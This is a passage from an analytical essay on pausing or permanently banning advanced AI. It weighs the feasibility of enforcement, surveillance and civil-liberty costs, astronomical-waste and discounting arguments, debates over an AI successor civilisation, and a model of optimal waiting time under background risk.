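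A fifty-year halt to AI would hold people back only compared with what they could have achieved with AI. If income per person grows by 2 percent a year without AI, people will be about 2.7 times as rich after fifty years. If AI would have added one percentage point to growth, they could have been 4.4 times as rich, so the halt costs them almost 40 percent of their potential income. If AI would have raised growth to 10 percent a year, they could have been 117 times as rich, and the halt costs them 98 percent of their potential income. In both cases, people living under the halt would still see their incomes nearly triple and would have no sense of a collapse. Heninger's claim that society would get by can be true even if the opportunity cost is huge, because getting by is relative to the present.

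### Technologies that stalled and bans that failed

Heninger thinks societies have held back several technologies, including nuclear power, without much disruption. Opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit warming, though it is not explicitly illegal. Medical rules have almost eliminated human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. One researcher in China has genetically modified human beings, and the authorities arrested him.

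Heninger also doubts that research simply moves to wherever the rules are loosest. Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research stayed in the West. He argues that when one country's rules destroy a centre of innovation, another centre rarely replaces it, since such centres depend on capital, education, the rule of law and much else.

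These technologies offered their developers little compared with AI. Nobody can charge the world for a cooler climate, and a drug company gains only modestly from a faster trial. Weapons are more comparable to AI because governments strongly want them, and attempts to restrict them have had mixed results. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons but continued to develop them. Heninger concludes that rules can prevent an invention much more easily than they can prevent others from copying it.

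Heninger's list of stalled technologies also leaves out bans that failed. Another reader gives the examples of drinking under Prohibition, illegal drug use, online file sharing and making silk outside China when China tried to keep production to itself. The reader suggests that all of these are much easier than nuclear power to carry out in secret and with few resources. Whether a ban on AI would work like the ones on Heninger's list may therefore depend on how much equipment AI requires, which changes over time.

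Training a frontier AI model currently takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), and nearly all of these chips come from a handful of factories. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that this amount falls to a third each year. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty for a halt that could last decades. The treaty would allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025.

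Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 such chips to train today. The table gives the time until 16 chips could train it in the same number of days. At half the recent pace, the requirement takes two years rather than one to fall threefold.

| Algorithmic progress during the halt | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| Recent pace | 8 |
| Half the recent pace | 16 |
| A fifth of the recent pace | 40 |
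| A tenth of the recent pace | 80 |

For the 16-chip limit to work for fifty years, the halt would have to cut algorithmic progress to less than a sixth of its recent pace. That may be possible. Heninger expects progress to slow dramatically as money and talent move to other industries. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that if governments made algorithmic research a crime, effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. Progress might not fall as far as effort, though. According to an analysis Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the techniques behind two large language models on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, which the treaty would allow anyone to own. Single inventions can also bring sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

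A fifty-year halt therefore has to restrict research as well as hardware, and the harm to civil liberty becomes serious once research is restricted.

### The police-state objection

Matthew Barnett thinks that a sufficiently long halt would probably need a worldwide police state. He argues that countries would be tempted to cheat, because one that developed advanced AI while others held back might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined. He doubts that voluntary cooperation would prevent this, since governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, which offer a country far smaller gains. A world government might prevent it, but creating one could mean going to war with countries that refused to join.

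He estimates that training a human-level AI could eventually take as few as 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. Computing has halved in price every two or three years since 1945, so even an international ban that made hardware ten times as expensive would add only about a decade of delay. Algorithms improve through small experiments and published ideas, and stopping that would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech. He also fears that a totalitarian culture could persist after the halt ended, much as people in the former East Germany still vote differently from those in the West decades after reunification.

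Nora Belrose, another critic of a pause, worries that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would make permanent tyranny much more likely. Permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so on her view a halt could cause the kind of loss it is meant to prevent.

Heninger replies that most proposed rules apply to hardware, and that at several stages of the supply chain only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work. Governments can also pursue people who move abroad. American prosecutors charged Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a failed cryptocurrency exchange, although he had moved himself and his company to the Bahamas. As for the temptation to cheat, policymakers have only other people's word that AI would make them fabulously rich, and they have heard grand promises about technology before. In the 1980s, Project Excalibur was supposed to destroy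 Soviet missiles by the dozen as they launched, but it proved infeasible.

The two sides disagree less about a fifty-year halt than they seem to. Matthew Barnett says that a police state would plausibly be necessary to keep AI from being developed for "more than a few decades", though he says he is unsure. According to Heninger, Barnett has also argued that existing institutions might manage fifty years by gradually tightening the rules. The two sides mainly disagree about what happens after those fifty years.

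A third reader of Heninger's essay thinks history is a poor guide to a halt on AI because surveillance is about to become much cheaper. Once efficient chips make it affordable, the reader expects swarms of autonomous drones to police large areas and governments to ban things they could never have banned before. If so, past failures such as Prohibition are weaker evidence that a halt would fail. Past successes are also weaker evidence that a halt would be harmless, because a government that no longer had to fear an uprising would have less reason to limit its bans to AI.

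### What inspectors would have to check

Recent work on verification gives specific examples of what enforcing a halt could involve. Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, international search warrants, sting operations, lie detectors and software that records what people do on their work computers. Many have precedents. For instance, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member country, though no country has yet requested one.

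These measures would heavily burden the people they covered, but Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. While that remains true, a halt requires close monitoring of one profession and its machines rather than of everyone. But he warns that governments could misuse the same tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

If AI systems learn to do AI research themselves, inspectors could no longer rely on finding the experts, because a secret project would need only chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Peter Barnett adds that a trained model can be copied like any other software, and that nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. A halt that began after a model could do AI research would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, down to small clusters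 of chips. Heninger's comparison with nuclear power therefore gets weaker the later a halt begins, because he himself distinguishes preventing an invention from preventing its spread.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, is more pessimistic about long halts than short ones. He thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. Over decades, he thinks, the difficulty of restricting algorithmic research could make the whole effort fail. High confidence that no secret project existed anywhere would require a surveillance system he calls "extremely scary". He also points out that there is no neutral body above the great powers to run it, so one dominant country or bloc might end up controlling enforcement.

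Rivals also have to be able to react in time if one of them cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have both paused, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work, it would need about twelve months to catch up. It would need more than six because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. The shorter this warning time, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating:

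*monitoring needed = temptation to cheat ÷ warning time*

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth its cost only if the warning time is at least 6.9 months. But he assumes that both countries keep doubling their computing power every six months, so a country that cheated could catch up faster and faster. The warning time drops below 6.9 months after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would have reason to enter it.

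Gan chose these values as illustrations, and no country could double its computing power every six months for fifty years, so the model can't be used to forecast when a long halt would collapse. But it gives good reason to think a halt of decades would have to limit the supply of chips as well as the training of AI. Some of Scher's measures would do this by monitoring chip factories and design software to ensure that AI chips stop improving. Scientists use the same kinds of chips for simulations unrelated to AI. The longer the halt, the harder it would be to leave other industries alone, as Heninger assumes a halt would.

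Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their proposed treaty, since it would centralise AI hardware and track researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That danger arises only if those people can make the superintelligence obey them, and Scher and colleagues also argue that developers are not on track to achieve this. Their case for a halt rests mostly on the risk of extinction, so anyone who thinks that risk is small has much less reason to accept decades of monitoring.

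### Fifty years as a lifetime

Heninger asks how society would fare under a halt. The reader who raised cheap surveillance also objects that fifty or sixty years is long enough for them and most of the people they love to die of old age. They are not sure this is any better than a dystopia.

A typical person alive today can expect to live roughly another fifty years. Carlsmith puts deaths worldwide at about 60 million a year. At that rate, three billion people would die during the halt, and the real number would be higher because the world's population is ageing. Advanced AI would have prevented only some of these deaths, and none if it had taken fifty years to arrive anyway or had ended in catastrophe. But for the people it would have saved, the halt would be much the same as a permanent ban.

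The reader goes further and suggests that losing another generation to old age might be almost as bad as extinction. That is hard to accept even for someone who cares only about people now alive, because extinction next year would kill the same people decades earlier, along with the children who would have outlived the halt. The objection does show that "society gets by" describes only the people who survive the halt.

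### Beyond fifty years

Heninger says that most of his evidence comes from pauses of about fifty years, which he thinks makes it useful for judging a halt of a hundred years but much less useful for one of a thousand. A halt with no agreed end could stretch from a hundred years to a thousand. Matthew Barnett points out that Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months and became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett expects a halt to AI to be extended by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. If hardware kept improving during the halt, the sudden leap on resuming would also look more frightening every year.

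Heninger doubts that a police state would be better than ordinary rules at enforcing a thousand-year halt. He argues that an institution survives only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping, and he thinks the Soviet Union fell because even its elite stopped believing in it. His argument is a reason to prefer milder rules, but it doesn't make it likely that forty generations in a row would agree to keep them.

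Surviving 45 years without disaster is also weak evidence about the long run, because a society facing a 1 percent chance of disaster each year still has a 64 percent chance of avoiding one for 45 years. Heninger himself cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that biological threats have about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century. Spread evenly, that is less than 2 percent over a fifty-year halt, which is easily worth accepting if AI is as dangerous as Heninger's opponents believe. If the same hazard continued for a thousand years, the total risk would be 29 percent. The history of reactors, vaccine trials and geoengineering offers no evidence about whether the hazard would fall.

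## A delay weighed against the whole future

Heninger judges a halt by how well people would live during it. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might live afterwards, perhaps for billions of years, and fifty years is very short by comparison. Bostrom makes this comparison in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He first argues for extreme haste, but concludes that safety is far more important than speed. He wrote about advanced technology in general, so his argument applies to AI to the extent that AI determines when people can settle other stars.

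### Lives lost per second

Stars already give off vast amounts of energy that nobody uses, and Bostrom estimates how many people it could support. He counts only the roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for a century, every century of delay forfeits 10²³ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay forfeits more than ten trillion lives.

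The loss is far greater if people could live as computer simulations. Machines powered by a single star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and Bostrom puts the human brain at 10¹⁷ or less. One star could then power 10²⁵ simulated minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, so each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ lives. This estimate assumes that simulated people would be conscious and that their lives would matter as much as ours.

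Bostrom later considered a much larger region, with up to 10²⁰ stars, and estimated that it could support a total of about 10³⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones. All of these figures are estimates of what is possible, not forecasts, and they assume that people or their machines can reach other stars, that the lives there would be worth living, and that no other civilisation has arrived first.

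If delay were the only consideration, speeding up technology would do more good than almost any charity, because settling space one second sooner would add trillions of lives. The same reasoning applies to anyone, utilitarian or not, who adds up good lives, friendships or works of art without discounting later ones.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

A catastrophe before settlement would lose every later second as well. Suppose the resources of the galaxies last a billion years and produce the same value in each of them. A delay of one year then loses a billionth of the total, while a catastrophe loses all of it. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point therefore gains 1 percent of the total, which is as much as a delay of ten million years would lose:

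*longest delay worth accepting = reduction in catastrophe risk × lifetime of the resources*

Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom says that one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

Counting lives gives the same answer. A billion years is ten million centuries, so at 10²³ lives per century the whole future contains 10³⁰ lives, and one percent of that is 10²⁸. Ten million years is 100,000 centuries, which also contain 10²⁸ lives. With digital minds both numbers are 10¹⁵ times larger, so the comparison doesn't change. Someone who finds 10²⁹ lives per second absurd can use a much smaller number and still reach Bostrom's conclusion.

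However, the result depends on how long humanity's future lasts. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord considers a future of a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species. He finds that bringing progress forward by one year is then about as valuable as improving humanity's chance of survival by one in a million, which he thinks is much easier to achieve.

| How long the future lasts | Share lost by a ten-year delay | Longest delay worth accepting to cut catastrophe risk by one percentage point |
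|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1% | 10 years |
| 1 million years | 0.001% | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 0.000001% | 10 million years |

The first row matters more than it may seem, because a civilisation facing a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year would survive for only about a thousand years on average, however long the stars burned. Bostrom's ratio therefore holds only if the yearly risk falls almost to zero once humanity has got through its present dangers. That could happen if people spread to other stars, since a disaster at one need not affect the others.

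Discounting has a similar effect. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about ten years, and at 2 percent a year it justifies about six months. The argument for great patience therefore works only at a rate very close to zero. Ord defends a rate of exactly zero for value, as opposed to money. He cites experiments in which people choosing benefits for others, such as future generations, cared little about when those benefits arrived.

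### Galaxies that move out of reach

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates what a delay would put permanently out of reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything sent from Earth to reach them, even at the speed of light. Light leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, a region containing about 20 billion galaxies.

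The radius, about 16.5 billion light years, shrinks by about one light year each year. A sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, so the proportion of volume lost is about three times the proportion of radius lost, or 3 ÷ 16.5 billion. That is roughly one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year.

| Delay before setting out | Share of the reachable galaxies that slips away |
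|---|---|
| A million years | one in 5,000 |
| Ten million years | one in 500 |
| A hundred million years | one in 50 |
| A billion years | one in five |
| Ten billion years | four in five |

Losing 1 percent takes about fifty million years, so on this measure reducing risk by one percentage point would justify an even longer delay than Bostrom suggested. Slower spacecraft would reach far fewer galaxies, but each year of delay would reduce that number by about the same proportion. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth of the volume. Three galaxies a year is an enormous loss in absolute terms, but Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, argues that the proportion is what matters, and he sees no reason to rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of ever setting out by one part in five billion.

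Delay also wastes energy in the galaxies that remain within reach, but possibly not much. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light over their whole lives. Dropping the same matter into a black hole would release about 5.7 percent of its mass as energy. If future engineers could use that energy, the starlight lost while humanity waited would hardly matter. Bostrom treats unused energy as lost for good, so his figure of trillions of lives per second probably overstates the loss from delay if most of the matter can still be used later.

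This assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that the model is not settled. If the acceleration stopped, these limits on travel would no longer apply, and waiting might not put any galaxies permanently out of reach.

### When the end moves too

Bostrom assumes that the stars determine when humanity's future ends, so if humanity starts using them a year later, it has one year less to use them. But humanity might cause its own extinction before then, and when that happens might depend on how fast it progresses. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord shows that this can turn the usual argument for faster progress into an argument against it.

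If we graph quality of life over time as a line that rises steadily and drops to zero on the day humanity ends, the total value of the future is the area under the line. Bringing all progress forward by a year shifts the line left, and delaying it shifts the line right. The effect on the area depends on whether the date of humanity's end shifts too.

Suppose life is worth 10 points this year and improves by 10 points every year, and that humanity ends after five years. The total is 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50, or 150 points. Now suppose a burst of progress takes everyone straight to next year's level. If an asteroid ends humanity on a fixed date, people still get five years, now worth 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 points. The total rises to 200 because a year at 60 points replaces one at 10. If humanity is instead ended by a weapon that people invent once they know enough, they also invent it a year sooner.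 They get only four years, worth 20, 30, 40 and 50 points, and the total falls to 140 because they have lost the first year. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

| Change to progress | Total if the end date is fixed | Total if the end date moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
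| None | 150 | 150 |
| One year earlier | 200 | 140 |
| One year later, with an extra year at the present level | 110 | 160 |

A delay loses 40 points if the end date is fixed but gains 10 if the delay pushes that date back. Someone who is certain that advanced AI will kill everyone soon after it arrives, whenever that is, should therefore welcome a delay even if it does nothing for safety, because it would give people more years like the present ones.

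Ord doesn't try to settle whether humanity's end date is more likely to be fixed or to depend on the pace of progress. The sun burning out and asteroid strikes have fixed dates, whereas nuclear war, resource exhaustion and terminal bureaucracy could come sooner if progress were faster. Judging by how long humans and other mammals have survived, he puts natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century. He thinks progress appears to be creating larger dangers than that, so it is a serious possibility that the end date depends on progress.

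Speeding up progress can still have the better expected result even if the end date would probably move. In Ord's example, the final years are ten times as good as the present ones. Bringing progress forward by a year then gains the value of nine present years if the end date is fixed and loses the value of one if it moves. A 10 percent chance of a fixed date is enough to break even, since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. If the final years were a million times as good, a one-in-a-million chance would be enough. A potentially vast future therefore makes it hard to argue that a delay loses nothing, although the loss may be a tiny share of the future's total value.

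Other kinds of progress would continue during a delay to AI, so the delay would change the shape of the line as well as its position. Ord suggests that if faster progress overall turned out to be harmful, the right response might be to speed up moral and institutional progress and perhaps slow down technology.

### Speed and direction

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, argues that faster progress only gets humanity to the same destination sooner. He has also argued that economic, technological and social progress must run into limits long before human society ends. If so, quality of life eventually levels off. Suppose it reaches its highest level a thousand years from now and stays there for a million years, until a fixed end date. If a ten-year delay postpones that level by ten years, people lose ten of those million years, or 0.001 percent.

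Advanced AI might instead permanently raise the rate of progress, so that never having it would put humanity further and further behind. A delay would not have this effect as long as development later resumed. Ord makes the same point about agriculture, which people invented independently in at least five parts of the world. Inventing it earlier in one place probably brought its benefits forward, but they would have come eventually.

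The philosopher Nick Beckstead agrees in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013) that the long-term future matters enormously, but denies that preventing existential catastrophe is the only important way to improve it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Speeding up development* lists the three kinds of benefit he distinguishes: immediate good, such as curing a child's blindness; faster development, which brings later benefits forward; and "trajectory changes", which alter the long-term course of civilisation. Preventing extinction is only one kind of trajectory change.

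The people who first control advanced AI might fix a civilisation's values permanently. If a delay gave them time to choose better values, and every later year was 1 percent better as a result, the benefit would equal that of raising the chance of survival from, say, 80 percent to 80.8 percent. But if the delay let a more repressive government take the lead, every later year might be 1 percent worse. In either case, the effect on values would matter far more than the few years lost.

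### A valuable future without humans

Matthew Barnett, who warned that a long halt might require a police state, also objects to using Bostrom's argument to defend a delay. He argues that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the stars, whereas AI systems that killed or displaced humans might settle them and have lives worth living. An impartial utilitarian, who values wellbeing regardless of who has it, would then consider the loss much smaller than the whole future. Barnett thinks many advocates of delay rely on an unstated preference for the human species.

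He compares the change to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone alive dies and other people take over. He thinks it would be terrible for AI to kill the people now living, but he argues that this harm falls on a particular group of people, and that nobody should multiply it by trillions of future lives if the future would still contain trillions of good lives. He also accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay, for example by arguing that AI systems would not be conscious or would create immense suffering, but he objects that advocates of delay rarely make that case.

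Barnett is right that an AI takeover isn't equivalent to an asteroid, but Bostrom's ratio is so large that it still supports long delays after a large correction. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth 90 percent as much as a human one. A takeover then loses a tenth of the future's value, and cutting its probability by one percentage point justifies a delay of one million years instead of ten million. If the AI civilisation would be worth 99.9 percent as much, the same cut still justifies 10,000 years. A ten-year delay would not be justified only if the AI civilisation were worth, on average, at least about 99.9999 percent as much as a human one.

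Barnett thinks a future shaped by AIs might well be worth more than one shaped by humans. Because little is known about future AI values, he sees no reason to assume they would be worse than human values, and he warns that delay could entrench human faults. When one critic argued that this uncertainty favours caution, Barnett replied that the same reasoning could also favour acceleration. He would rather judge a delay by its effects on people alive today, which are easier to estimate.

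Barnett's critics deny that the uncertainty is symmetrical. One argues that people share genes and culture with the next generation, so their descendants will probably care about many of the same things, while an AI might not. Barnett answers that developers will shape AI with human writing and deliberate training. That should give AI systems some human values, but it doesn't guarantee that they would keep them after taking over. We also know that human lives can be worth living, but nobody has established whether an AI can have experiences at all. If AIs can't, a civilisation made up only of them would contain no wellbeing, however impressive it might be.

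Waiting would also let people learn more before making an irreversible choice. If humans stay in control and later discover that AI systems have rich and happy lives, they can still create many such systems, but if AI systems take control and turn out to feel nothing, nobody may be able to undo the takeover. This is a good reply to Barnett if humans would use what they learned, but his worry about entrenched human values is a reason to doubt they would.

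An AI takeover could also be worse than extinction if it led to suffering on a vast scale, and preventing it would then be worth more. In the earlier calculation, if an AI civilisation would be as bad as a human one would be good, the delay worth accepting doubles from ten million years to twenty million. But humans could also create vast suffering, including among the AI systems they owned, so this risk favours delay only if delay makes such suffering less likely overall.

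Finally, people displaced by AI would have claims of their own. On most moral views, killing someone is wrong even if an equally happy person replaces them. One of Barnett's critics adds that people now alive have obligations to the next few generations and no right to give their influence away to machines. Neither claim depends on the future being vast or on a belief that only humans matter.

Barnett replies that the interests of living people often favour speed. In his example, a ten-year pause cuts the risk of AI killing everyone from 2 percent to 1 percent. About 68 million people would die each year during the pause, or 680 million in total, about 8.3 percent of the world's population. If AI could have saved all of them, the pause would lose more than eight times as many lives in expectation as it saves. That assumption is generous, since AI would not prevent every death from the day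 it arrived. But his example shows how much of the case for this pause depends on future people. Bostrom's 2026 paper examines the trade-off for people now alive in more detail.

Barnett also suspects that most people care little about the species as such. He imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive enjoys a century of utopia, then they die painlessly and sentient aliens replace them. In the second, everyone alive endures two years of misery, then they die painfully and new humans replace them. Most people would probably choose the first. But people alive today also suffer far more in the second, so the choice shows little about how much people value having human successors. A fairer test would give the living the same lives and deaths in both cases.

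### A short delay that ends

On the impersonal view, a ten-year delay loses very little of the future, provided that it ends and improves safety somewhat. If the future lasts a billion years, the delay loses one part in a hundred million. If it also cuts the risk of losing that future by one percentage point, the gain is about a million times the loss. Even if Barnett's objection removes 99 percent of this gain, what remains is still about ten thousand times the loss.

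The loss is still large in absolute terms, though. By Bostrom's lower estimate, ten years of delay forfeits 10²² lives, so on this view a delay that achieved nothing would be a terrible waste. The same reasoning gives great weight to any background risk that the delay prolongs and to any chance that the delay never ends. Suppose that most of the future's value depends on advanced AI, and that the ten-year delay has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a permanent ban. In expectation, that chance alone loses about 0.1 percent of the future's value, which is 100,000 times as much as the ten years themselves. A delay that cut the transition risk by one percentage point would still be worth it, but if the chance of a permanent ban were 2 percent, it would not.

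## Advanced AI never built

For the first century, people living under a permanent ban on advanced AI would notice no difference from a long delay. But if civilisation survives a delay, it can still have whatever advanced AI offers. A permanent ban rules that out, and background risk continues for as long as there are people. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, civilisation has a 90 percent chance of lasting another century, a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand.

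Someone who prefers a permanent ban to any delay, however long, must think that launching advanced AI would still not be worth the risk after centuries of safety research. Hardly anyone defends that position, even among those most afraid of AI.

### Critics who still want it built

In June 2022 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, said the institute's leaders thought that never building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be "the worst catastrophe in history" and would lose nearly all of the future's value. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the statement in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023) and adds that Yudkowsky regularly says much the same. Bensinger counts rushing into superintelligence and never building it as the two worst outcomes. He considers taking far too long to build it a much milder mistake, of the kind to expect in a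 realistic future that goes fairly well.

On a literal reading of the 2022 view, a world without AGI keeps only 5 percent of the value of a successful launch. Launching would then have a better expected result than never launching at any transition risk below 95 percent. MIRI's leaders can still oppose a launch today because they think the risk is higher than that and that waiting is possible.

Mowshowitz agrees that never building AGI would be tragic, but considers it far less tragic than everyone dying. Forced to choose between launching and never launching, he would accept an extinction risk above 2 percent but far below 50 percent. If he goes by expected value alone, this implies that a ban would forfeit less than half the value of a successful launch. His limit may also reflect risk aversion or extra weight on people now alive.

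Yudkowsky and Soares set out their proposal in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their book. Member countries would neither build superintelligence nor permit work that brings it materially closer. A new international agency would supervise large clusters of AI chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a forbidden project, even in a country that never joined. The treaty would have no end date and contains no plan for resuming development. Yudkowsky and Soares say governments can stop the race without taking the extra, difficult step of agreeing on how AI should eventually continue.

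They do seem to want development to resume. Bostrom notes that they suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to help the world through the transition. Those people would have to be born, grow up and learn the field, so this plan alone implies a wait of perhaps thirty years. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, call for a halt until development can go ahead without risks such as extinction and misuse. Both proposals are therefore meant to be temporary, though neither sets an end date.

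### Estimates of background risk

How long a halt can safely last depends on background risk, and there is good evidence about the risk from natural causes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer a limit on that risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting so long, so they treat that rate as a ceiling. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that as well. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the probable ceiling to 1 in 870,000 a year.

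Survivorship could bias this reasoning, because only species that survive long enough to develop science can estimate their extinction rate from their own history. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested several models of how long that development takes, and in most of them the correction for this bias is small. If extinction rates were high, the survivors would mostly be species that developed science quickly, so their histories would be short. The argument fails only if developing science takes a nearly fixed period of about 200,000 years, which the three researchers find implausible.

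The ceiling excludes dangers that people create, and the same method provides very little information about them. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Even if they had carried a 2.8 percent chance of extinction every year, humanity would still have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving until now. The historical record is barely enough to distinguish that rate from one a thousand times lower.

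Estimates of human-made risk depend on judgement. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by AI at 1 in 10. That leaves roughly 7 percent for everything else. Engineered pandemics make up about half of that, at 1 in 30, while asteroid impacts contribute only one in a million.

The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures from a forecasting tournament it held in 2022. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with an excellent record in earlier contests, gave human extinction by 2100 a 1 percent chance, including about 0.4 percent from AI. The median expert gave it 6 percent, including 3 percent from AI. Subtracting medians is crude, but it suggests a non-AI risk of about 0.6 percent from the superforecasters' figures and 3 percent from the experts'. Nobody has a track record in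 predicting events of this kind, and the tournament figures cover only extinction, whereas Ord also includes disasters that people survive but from which civilisation never recovers.

Scott Alexander's estimate is much higher, at least a 50 percent chance that a world without AI ends up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. He thinks synthetic biology is the most likely cause. Otherwise he expects a mixture of economic stagnation, authoritarian government and falling birth rates to impoverish the world. His figure combines extinction with decline, which may be reversible. Venezuela's economy collapsed within a few years, but its people could still rebuild it. If only a tenth of Alexander's 50 percent is irreversible, his background risk is 5 percent a century, which is less than Ord's.

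Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, lower than the 50 percent chance of death or dystopia he sees without AI, but he doesn't conclude that the world should hurry. He thinks short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the other dangers. In an AI Impacts essay on life without AI, Heninger accepts that the problems Alexander describes are all real but thinks none of them comes close to a 50 percent chance of death or dystopia. He expects the typical person to be much richer in a hundred years even without AGI, and points out that political trends look bad over the past decade but wonderful over the past century. He also thinks biosecurity experts have been more successful than AI safety researchers, citing strict rules in the main research countries and treaties against biological weapons.

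### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model that turns these estimates into a waiting time, chosen to maximise the chance that civilisation survives both the wait and the launch. Let *r* be the background risk per year, *P* the current transition risk, and *k* the yearly rate of safety progress.

Another year of waiting lowers the transition risk by *kP*. It also exposes civilisation to a background catastrophe with probability *r*. That catastrophe changes the outcome only if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − *P*, so the year costs *r*(1 − *P*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as *kP* is larger than *r*(1 − *P*). The two are equal, and the time to launch has come, when

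*P = r ÷ (r + k)*

Suppose the transition risk starts at 20 percent, safety progress cuts it by 5 percent a year, and background risk is 0.1 percent a year. The first year of waiting lowers the transition risk by one percentage point, while background risk adds only 0.08 points to the total risk. The yearly reduction shrinks over time, and it equals the added background risk once the transition risk has fallen to 0.1 ÷ 5.1, or about 2 percent. With continuous progress, that takes 46 years.

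| Background risk | Chance per century | Best wait | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for natural causes (0.007% a year) | 0.7% | 99 years | 99% |
| Ord's figure for engineered pandemics alone | 3.3% | 68 years | 97% |
| Ord's figures for all causes except AI | 7.4% | 52 years | 95% |
| A round 0.1% a year | 9.5% | 46 years | 94% |
| Alexander's 50%, all counted as irreversible (0.69% a year) | 50% | 10 years | 82% |

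Launching immediately gives an 80 percent chance of success in every row. If only half of Alexander's 50 percent is irreversible, the best wait rises from 10 years to 26, and if only a tenth is, it rises to 60. Whether he means extinction or decline therefore matters more here than whether he or Ord is the better judge of pandemics.

When background risk is low, missing the best launch date by a few decades does little harm. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, waiting two centuries leaves an 82 percent chance of success, slightly better than launching today. At Alexander's rate, waiting more than about 22 years is worse than launching today, and waiting a century leaves a 50 percent chance. A permanent ban gives no chance of success in any row, because civilisation eventually suffers a background catastrophe.

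High initial danger lengthens the best wait, but less than one might expect. If a launch today had a 99 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the best wait would be 78 years at a background risk of 0.1 percent and 42 years at Alexander's rate. These figures assume 5 percent safety progress a year, which is generous for people who think the field has barely begun, so Yudkowsky and Soares's own figure would presumably be longer.

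A single government may also have a different launch threshold from humanity as a whole, because it cares about its own survival. If its leaders see a 2 percent yearly chance that a war destroys their country, they would launch once the transition risk falls below 2 ÷ 7, or 29 percent, while humanity's threshold is 2 percent. Safety research that lowers the risk from 35 to 25 percent could make matters worse, because it would persuade these leaders to launch when humanity should still wait for decades.

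### Whether AI would remove the background risk

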